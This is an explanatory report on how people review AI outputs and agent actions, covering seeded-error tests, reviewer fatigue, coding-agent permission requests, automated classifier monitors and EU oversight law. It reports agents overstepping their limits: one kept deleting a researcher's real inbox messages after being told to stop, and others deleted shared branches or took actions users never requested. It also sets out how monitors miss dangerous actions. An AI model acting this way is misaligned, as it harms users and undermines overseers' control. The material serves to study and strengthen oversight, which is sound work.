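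Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, and the losses from a missed error and from a repair are both measured in minutes. Checking is not worth the time when the error rate is below the break-even rate. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a missed error loses 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, so the break-even rate is about 0.85 percent. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong, the reviewer should check each for about 12 minutes and will catch 92 percent of the errors. If 2 percent are wrong, the best checking time is about four minutes and the catch rate is 58 percent. The more accurate system therefore takes less time to review, but 0.85 percent of outputs are still wrong after review in both cases.

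Lijo's model describes an ideal reviewer who knows the error rate, and Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers rather than people. Most of the prevalence research concerns images. When people review letters, code or prescriptions, it is uncertain how much their catch rate falls as errors become rarer, so an organisation should measure it again after each upgrade.

### How airports seed errors

The prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets.

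Airports already test security screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

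Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88 percent of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to be flawed or implausible. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as a shoe heel. Others showed something no terrorist would do, like leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent of the images of bags.

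If screeners can recognise projected threats as fakes, their hit rate partly measures how well they spot fakes, so a high hit rate can't prove that they find real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent, but that figure comes from a different test and doesn't contradict a high hit rate on projected threats.

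### Running a seeded-error test

An organisation can adapt the airport method to other kinds of review in five steps.

1. Choose realistic errors. The best source is the system's own mistakes, from the silent trial and from later complaints. The set should also include rare errors that would do great harm, and omissions, such as a discharge letter that leaves out an allergy. Before the test, colleagues who don't review these cases should try to pick out the seeded ones. If they can do so from the formatting alone, the seeds need more work.
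2. Set the frequency. Seeds should be no more common than genuine errors. In a queue of 500 cases with 10 genuine errors a day, five seeds raise the share of wrong outputs from 2 to 3 percent. At four minutes each, they take 20 minutes to review. They should arrive at random times and reach every reviewer and shift.
3. Keep the seeds from causing harm. Engineers should build them from copies of closed cases and never alter a live patient's record. The software should mark each seed where the reviewer can't see it and block the output whatever the reviewer decides. Engineers should test that block before the first seed enters the queue. Someone with the list must always be reachable, in case a reviewer phones a ward about a patient who doesn't exist.
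4. Score the results. For each seed, record its type, whether the reviewer stopped it, how long the review took and how far into the shift it came. Calculate the false reversal rate for the same weeks.
5. Give feedback. Immediately after the decision, tell the reviewer that the case was seeded and show them the error. This also makes clear that the AI system did not make the mistake, so the seeds are less likely to reduce trust in it.

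Seeding one kind of error may not help reviewers catch other kinds. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. They mixed in 50 extra trials, each with a target and feedback. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. If every seeded error is a wrong dose, reviewers may look harder for wrong doses but still overlook a missing allergy.

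### How much a score can tell

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 63 to 84 percent. An organisation that requires 70 percent can't yet tell whether its reviewers meet that standard. Even if they caught 180 of 240, the interval would be 69 to 80 percent, which still includes 70. At five seeded errors a day, it takes 12 working days to test 60 and 48 to test 240.

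The breakdown by type is often more useful than the total. The 45 errors caught could be 40 of 45 wrong doses and 5 of 15 missing allergies. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but the engineers would know to start with missing allergies, perhaps by putting the allergy list beside the letter.

As with practice scores, results for individual reviewers are too uncertain to use for ranking staff. The group's interval is also somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the 60 results as independent and ignores differences between reviewers.

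### Objections to seeding errors

Some staff will see seeded errors as a trap. Managers can ease much of this concern by telling everyone beforehand that seeds exist, roughly how common they are, who sees the scores and what happens after a low score. Only the timing and content need to stay secret. Airports link low scores to retraining, which is reasonable when the screener is the likely cause. In a new review process, managers should first use the scores to improve the process, since retraining won't help someone who has 30 seconds for a four-minute task.

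Seeding also raises the error rate, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. In Becker and colleagues' third experiment, extra trials raised detection of targets in the ordinary trials from 68 to 76 percent. The catch rate measured during seeding therefore applies only while the seeding continues, so a hospital that stops after a month can't keep quoting that month's rate.

An organisation might welcome the extra alertness and keep the seeds permanently. This may lead to more false reversals, though the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but the earlier project with bursts of frequent targets found one. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, also found an increase among 290 people who labelled images of white blood cells on a commercial app. A third of the images had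 known answers and came with feedback. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in that third from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

Seeding, or inserting known cases, may not be the best way to catch more errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. However, double review without seeding does not measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

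### Working out the time budget

A KPMG partner writes in an opinion piece for Business Today that a team that reviewed 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that "review can quietly become approval". The article has no data, but the arithmetic supports the warning. At four minutes each, 500 cases need more than 33 hours of review a day. If one person can review attentively for five hours a day, the work takes seven people. Two people would have 72 seconds per case, so a catch rate measured at four minutes per case would no longer apply.

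Here are four ways out, assuming 10 errors a day and a catch rate of 75 percent in every case:

| Option | Cases reviewed per day | Hours | Errors stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff, who review everything | 500 | 33 | 7 or 8 |
| Random sample | 150 | 10 | About 2 |
| Fewer cases, chosen by risk (with 7 of the 10 errors among them) | 150 | 10 | About 5 |
| Automated first check that flags 7 errors and 49 right outputs, plus a random sample of 94 unflagged cases | 150 | 10 | About 6 |

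Adding reviewers is the simplest solution, and it may be the right one for decisions that can kill someone. But a majority vote makes results worse when individual reviewers are wrong more often than right. In another analysis by Epping and colleagues, where one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Stopping an output if either of two reviewers objects would work better. If each reviewer independently catches 49 percent of errors, together they catch 74 percent. In practice, they will miss some of the same errors, so the gain will be smaller, and they will also stop more correct outputs.

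Reviewing fewer cases works only if the organisation can tell which ones are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 500 cases a day, that is about 13 hours of review compared with 10. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference. If risky cases are poorly identified, the organisation could instead use the AI for only 150 cases a day and have people review them all.

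Reviewing a random sample stops few errors but helps estimate how many there are. Over 20 days, reviewers would check 3,000 cases and find about 45 errors. At the 75 percent catch rate measured in the seeded test, the sample probably contains about 60 errors, or 2 percent of cases.

An automated first check is cheap, but it too can miss errors, especially omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it's unclear how much extra work the flags would cause. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another study in which models caught inserted errors six to seven times as often as omissions.

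People should still review some unflagged cases, or they may treat the lack of a flag as proof that an output is right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food assistance. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review brought 25. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, these figures rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some types of error. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but any imperfect detector can miss errors that a review of unflagged cases could catch.

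Systems in which many AI agents interact may exceed any time budget for human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can become saturated before people can intervene. In that case, the organisation needs to limit what the agents can do without a person.

### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors over time because they no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. The most reliable systems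 may therefore need the most investment in training.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for this task in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

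The drop is worrying, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The researchers analysed past records and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The number of procedures also nearly doubled between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may miss more adenomas, and the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer of them. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

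The detection rate with AI also complicates the explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced, even though randomised trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at finding adenomas without AI. Different patients or a heavier workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI after its introduction.

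Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later colonoscopy study, finds that study's results reassuring. Skill loss is plausible enough to monitor, but the evidence does not yet show how common or lasting it is.

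An organisation can track reviewers' unaided accuracy by having each reviewer do a small share of cases, perhaps one in twenty, without seeing the AI's output. This also gives them practice. New staff need more unaided cases, because they may never have learned the task by hand.

### What to monitor after launch

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each output, what kind of review it was, how severe any defect was and when someone discovered it. A hospital or bank could keep the same record. If staff find more errors after approval than during review, the review is probably weak. But finding few errors after approval is reassuring only if someone is looking for them, so the organisation should keep auditing a random sample of approved outputs.

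| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls for one type of error | The error has become rare, or a new version makes it look different | Add seeds of that type and show better evidence beside the output |
| Review time falls while cases stay equally difficult | The queue has grown, or reviewers have stopped reading | Compare the catch rates of fast and slow reviews |
| False reversals rise | Seeds are too common, or a new version is more accurate | Reduce the seeds and recalculate whether review helps |
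| Seeded errors are caught much more often than genuine ones | Reviewers recognise the seeds | Replace the seeds with recent real errors |
| Unaided accuracy falls | Loss of skill, less attention or harder cases | Compare results on a fixed set of cases and increase unaided practice |

The organisation should set the minimum catch rate before launch. If it requires 70 percent and reviewers catch 33 of 60 seeded errors, the 95 percent confidence interval is 42 to 67 percent. This is entirely below the requirement, so managers should redesign the review by giving people more time, fewer cases or better evidence. If a second test also falls short, the organisation should stop counting the review as a safeguard. It could then rely on automated checks and random audits for minor errors, but it should stop using the AI on cases where errors would be serious until it has another way to catch them.

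Review can also pass the catch-rate test and still do more harm than good. In the example with 500 cases, reviewers who catch 75 percent of errors reverse about two correct outputs for every error they catch. If reversing a correct output does as much harm as missing an error, the organisation should first have a second person confirm each reversal. If review still does more harm than good, the organisation should drop routine review wherever the law allows.

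A very accurate system may not need routine review, but an organisation would need evidence of that accuracy. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below Lijo's break-even rate of 0.85 percent, it would have to audit 352 outputs in a row without finding an error. The audits would have to cover the same kind of work, and the organisation would have to repeat them for each new version of the model.

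## Designing approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent takes many small actions, and some take effect immediately, so a reviewer can't wait to check the finished work, as they usually can with a letter. The agent has to ask for permission as it works. The best evidence on these requests comes from coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers get so many requests that many stop reading them, much as hospital staff do with alerts.

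### How a coding agent asks permission

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. When an action needs approval, the program holds it back until the developer answers.

Developers can decide some requests in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a deny rule blocks a tool, an ask rule always produces a request, and an allow rule lets the tool run. The program checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule.

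The program enforces these rules whatever the model proposes. An instruction typed to the agent is weaker because it only influences what the model tries to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

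### Why the requests pile up

Fixing a single bug can take dozens of commands, and each may need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

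Many requests also give people little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

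Many developers eventually turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

### What approval rates suggest about where to ask

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 percent of requests. By August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97 percent. However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

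Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent of commands if one in 500 were dangerous.

The 39 percent also needs careful interpretation. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another method or has changed her mind, so rejections don't measure how many errors were caught. They do suggest that people engage with plans. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language before the agent begins, and the developer is likely to have a view on how to do the job. A request to run one command interrupts her later, over a detail she delegated to avoid thinking about it.

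It makes sense for an agent to ask for approval of its plan at the start, and then only before steps with serious consequences. The later requests are needed because the agent may depart from the plan or meet something unexpected. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

A person asked to approve a single step may also miss a risk, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, an agent might copy a settings file into a documentation folder and later publish the folder. Each step looks harmless, but if the file contains a password, publishing the folder leaks it. The request to publish should therefore list what the agent has added to the folder.

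### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic compared human review with "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

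The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

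Adding these testers to the check would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5 percent, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the drop, though the people who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers blocked so few commands overall, because they missed about 83 percent of the dangerous ones even early in a session. On these figures, reducing the number of requests without improving them would still leave most dangerous commands unblocked.

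The company ran this study itself, on a feature it was about to make the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own at stake, and anyone who thought the test machine was disposable had little reason to refuse a destructive command. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, so it is hard to say how they would have behaved at work.

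The experiment also covered only one kind of error, so it doesn't show how well people or the check would notice an ordinary command aimed at the wrong database. The detection rate should be judged together with a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic had measured false alarms earlier, on different data.

People did much better in Yan's independent experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones. They had few requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the overreach was fairly benign, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of this group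 allowed. The studies differ too much to isolate the effect of any one feature, but 13.6 percent is evidently not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database.

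These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag, because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 24 serious cases in 10,000 sessions, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though serious cases were equally common in both modes.

Users may also have chosen manual approval for their riskier work. A language model graded the harm, and it could miss some of the same harms as the automated check. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, where people and the check judged the same commands.

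### How the automated check sorts actions

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In Claude Code, it sorts actions as follows:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, or an action that a narrow allow rule covers | It runs without a check |
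| Editing files inside the project folder | It runs without a check, because developers can review the changes through version control |
| Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks them |
| An action that matches an ask rule | The person decides |
| An action that matches a deny rule | The program blocks it |

The classifier is itself a language model. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks any action the first one flags. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Organisations can specify which code stores and services it should trust.

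When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves.

In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Both stages together would have blocked 0.4 percent, measured on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

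If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so only 17 percent of the actions it stopped would be dangerous. A person who received all these alerts would soon learn to ignore them. The best feature of the design is that most of the false alarms go to the agent instead, which usually needs only one more attempt after a false block.

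### Moving the trust problem to another machine

A fair objection is that the developer now has to trust the classifier instead of the agent. The developer can see an unnecessary request, but nobody receives a message when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action. The developer may then assume that the agent is acting safely because no requests arrive. A classifier from the same company as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

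*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant approval requests was often an automated reviewer that users could barely control.

Engineers can test a classifier far more thoroughly than they can test a person. They can run it on thousands of recorded actions after every change, and it doesn't tire. To test its classifier, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to insert harmful actions into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on cases that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the cases, the share of harmful actions it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

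This reply is convincing when the danger is visible in the command, but weaker when the answer depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

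Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers use. An organisation should test the classifier as it would test a reviewer, by planting dangerous actions in an isolated copy of its systems and by auditing a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

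### Rules that postpone the decision

Rules written in advance could give people more control without more interruptions. To test this, Yan had 35 of the participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rule-setting group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

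Participants who chose "ask" may have felt they had already taken a precaution, so the later request seemed less important, but this is only a guess. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

A rule saves the user's attention only if it decides a request without asking them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it full administrator rights. People with firm limits like these should set them as deny rules, which apply in every permission mode in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

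Software should be slow to create rules that automatically allow an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. For example, a tool that stops asking after ten approvals could grant permanent permission on the basis of ten careless clicks.

### How many requests a person can review

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate:

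Reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (request number − C)

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, and reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous request. Reliability stays at 1 up to request C, then falls by 0.02 with each further request until it reaches 0.2. If C is 25, the 45th request is 20 past capacity, so the reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching it if it is dangerous. From the 65th request onwards, the chance is 0.2.

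Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Software gave each action a risk score, sent actions that scored above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the others run. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one tires the reviewer.

| Capacity | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when referring everything |
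|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, referring every request did worse than referring 64 percent of them, and at every capacity it did worse than referring the best share. A simpler example shows why. Suppose a developer with a capacity of 25 receives 65 requests, including five dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The model predicts that she will catch 3.7 of the five on average. If rules remove 40 requests before they reach her but wrongly let one dangerous request through without her review, she will catch the other four.

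This is a simulation with no human participants. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Reviewers' real capacity is unknown, and the model includes no breaks in which they could recover. One person labelled all the actions. The best share would change with a different set of actions or a better risk score, so 64 percent is not a target for workplaces.

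The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent even early in a session. If reviewers start that low, an organisation has to improve the requests as well as reduce their number.

### Designing the reviewer's work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and agents learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

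Their proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption an approval rests on |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do alone, combine related changes into one review, and let software check what needs no judgement |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Watch for falling review times, and plant known errors |
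| Training | Practise the underlying task without AI |
| Workload | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long-running work |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving |

The position paper does not test its proposals together, and some could work against each other. A developer who has to explain every approval will tire sooner, so this kind of friction should be added after other measures have removed the routine requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

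With coding agents, it is especially hard to find a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the action, because the person who approves it usually wants the task finished. A second developer could approve changes to production systems, where the added delay is easiest to justify.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a plan with many steps. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some already oversee agents in ways other than approving actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52 percent said they check the result once it has finished.

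### Giving agents more freedom in stages

Graduated oversight matches the form of review to an action's risk, whether it can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. People approve a few actions beforehand, monitor others as they happen and review the rest in batches, with help from automated checks. As the agent proves reliable, the organisation relaxes the approval requirements.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval in its governance framework for AI agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

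It is difficult to decide when an agent has proved reliable. A long run of approvals is poor evidence if nobody read the requests. An organisation should instead count audited actions, as it would before dropping routine review. Auditing 299 actions in a row without finding a harmful one would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 100 is harmful. That might be enough for edits that developers can undo, but it is far too weak for deleting customer records.

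### What a request should show

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel copies of the code. Anthropic describes a similar incident, in which the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server although the user may have meant only local ones. A useful request might look like this:

| Part | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Effect | "Delete 14 branches from the shared server." |
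| Why it needs approval | "Your instruction did not mention the shared server. Three of the branches belong to colleagues." |
| Reversibility | "Two branches contain work that exists nowhere else. There is no backup." |
| Choices | "Delete all 14", "Delete only my local branches", "Don't delete anything" |

The request can show the raw command only when the developer clicks to see it. The surrounding program should work out the command's effect itself, for example by listing the branches and their owners, because the agent's description may be wrong. The program should also run exactly the action the developer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

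A refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, if a user refuses to let an agent delete the branches one way, it might try another.

### Deciding which actions need a person

An organisation can sort an agent's actions in seven steps.

1. List the actions from the logs of a few weeks' work, grouped by effect. "Deletes shared data" is a better category than "runs a shell command", because the same command can be harmless or disastrous.
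2. Remove access that the agent doesn't need, and block whatever it should never do. An agent without the password to the customer database can't damage it, and nobody has to review a request.
3. Let it run actions that stay inside the project and are easy to undo. Reading is usually safe, but files with passwords or personal data need a deny rule, since the agent could later send their contents elsewhere.
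4. Send the remaining actions to an automated check, after testing the check on past incidents and on a large sample of harmless actions.
5. Refer an action to a person if it could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, or if the answer depends on something only that person knows. The person must also have the time and information to judge it.
6. Count the requests per session, including those from other agents. If people stop catching seeded errors as a session goes on, combine requests, narrow the categories or share the work.
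7. Relax a requirement only after an audit, and restore it when a new version of the agent arrives.

The fifth step can use much the same test as an interrupting alert. A request is worthwhile if:

Chance that the action is wrong × chance that the person catches it × harm avoided > cost of the request

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, each error sets work back by 600 minutes, and each approval request takes one minute. Requests are then justified only if the reviewer catches at least a third of the errors. The people who blocked 59.6 percent would meet that threshold, but the testers who caught 13.6 percent would not. If each error sets work back by 10,000 minutes, catching 2 percent is enough, but an organisation facing errors that serious should not depend on a reviewer who catches so few. It should also account for the attention that each request takes from later ones.

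For a typical software team, the result might be:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Edit code inside the project | Run, then review all the changes together |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Run |
| Run a script that the agent has just written | Automated check |
| Send an email to a customer | The user approves the final text and recipient |
| Delete branches from a shared server | The user approves a list of what would be lost |
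| Change the structure of a production database | The user and a second developer approve, after a trial on a copy |
| Send passwords or private code to an outside service | Block |

A team that handles medical records would restrict what the agent can read much more, and a team that builds throwaway prototypes could let the agent do almost anything without approval on an isolated machine. If months pass without a justified refusal in one category of requests, the reviewers may have stopped reading them, so the team should insert a few deliberate errors as a test before it stops requiring approval for that category.

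## Meeting legal duties of human oversight

An organisation can't always drop a review step that catches few errors, because the law may require a person to take part. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to design them for human oversight, and requires the organisations that use them to assign suitable people to oversee them. European data protection law restricts important decisions made without real human involvement. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so each organisation has to decide what evidence would show that its review works.

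### When the AI Act's duties begin

The oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A sepsis model can therefore be high-risk as a medical device, while a coding agent that a team uses for ordinary software usually isn't.

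The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Organisations that use these systems have the same two deadlines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Official guidance includes the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but its interpretation doesn't bind the courts or other countries' regulators. A harmonised European standard on oversight would carry more weight because, once the European Commission has published a reference to it, providers who follow it are presumed under the Act to meet the requirements it covers.

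### What Article 14 requires of the design

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text in force since the Omnibus, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, can build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

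The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults. An overall accuracy figure would hardly be enough. A nurse also needs to know, for example, that the system's score is often too high on the day after surgery.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five abilities it requires, because people can know about the bias and still miss errors. The article mentions over-reliance but not alert fatigue, although the two can look alike in a log. A provider could therefore arguably satisfy this clause with a system whose warnings everyone dismisses unread. A regulator who objected would have to rely on the general requirement that oversight be effective.

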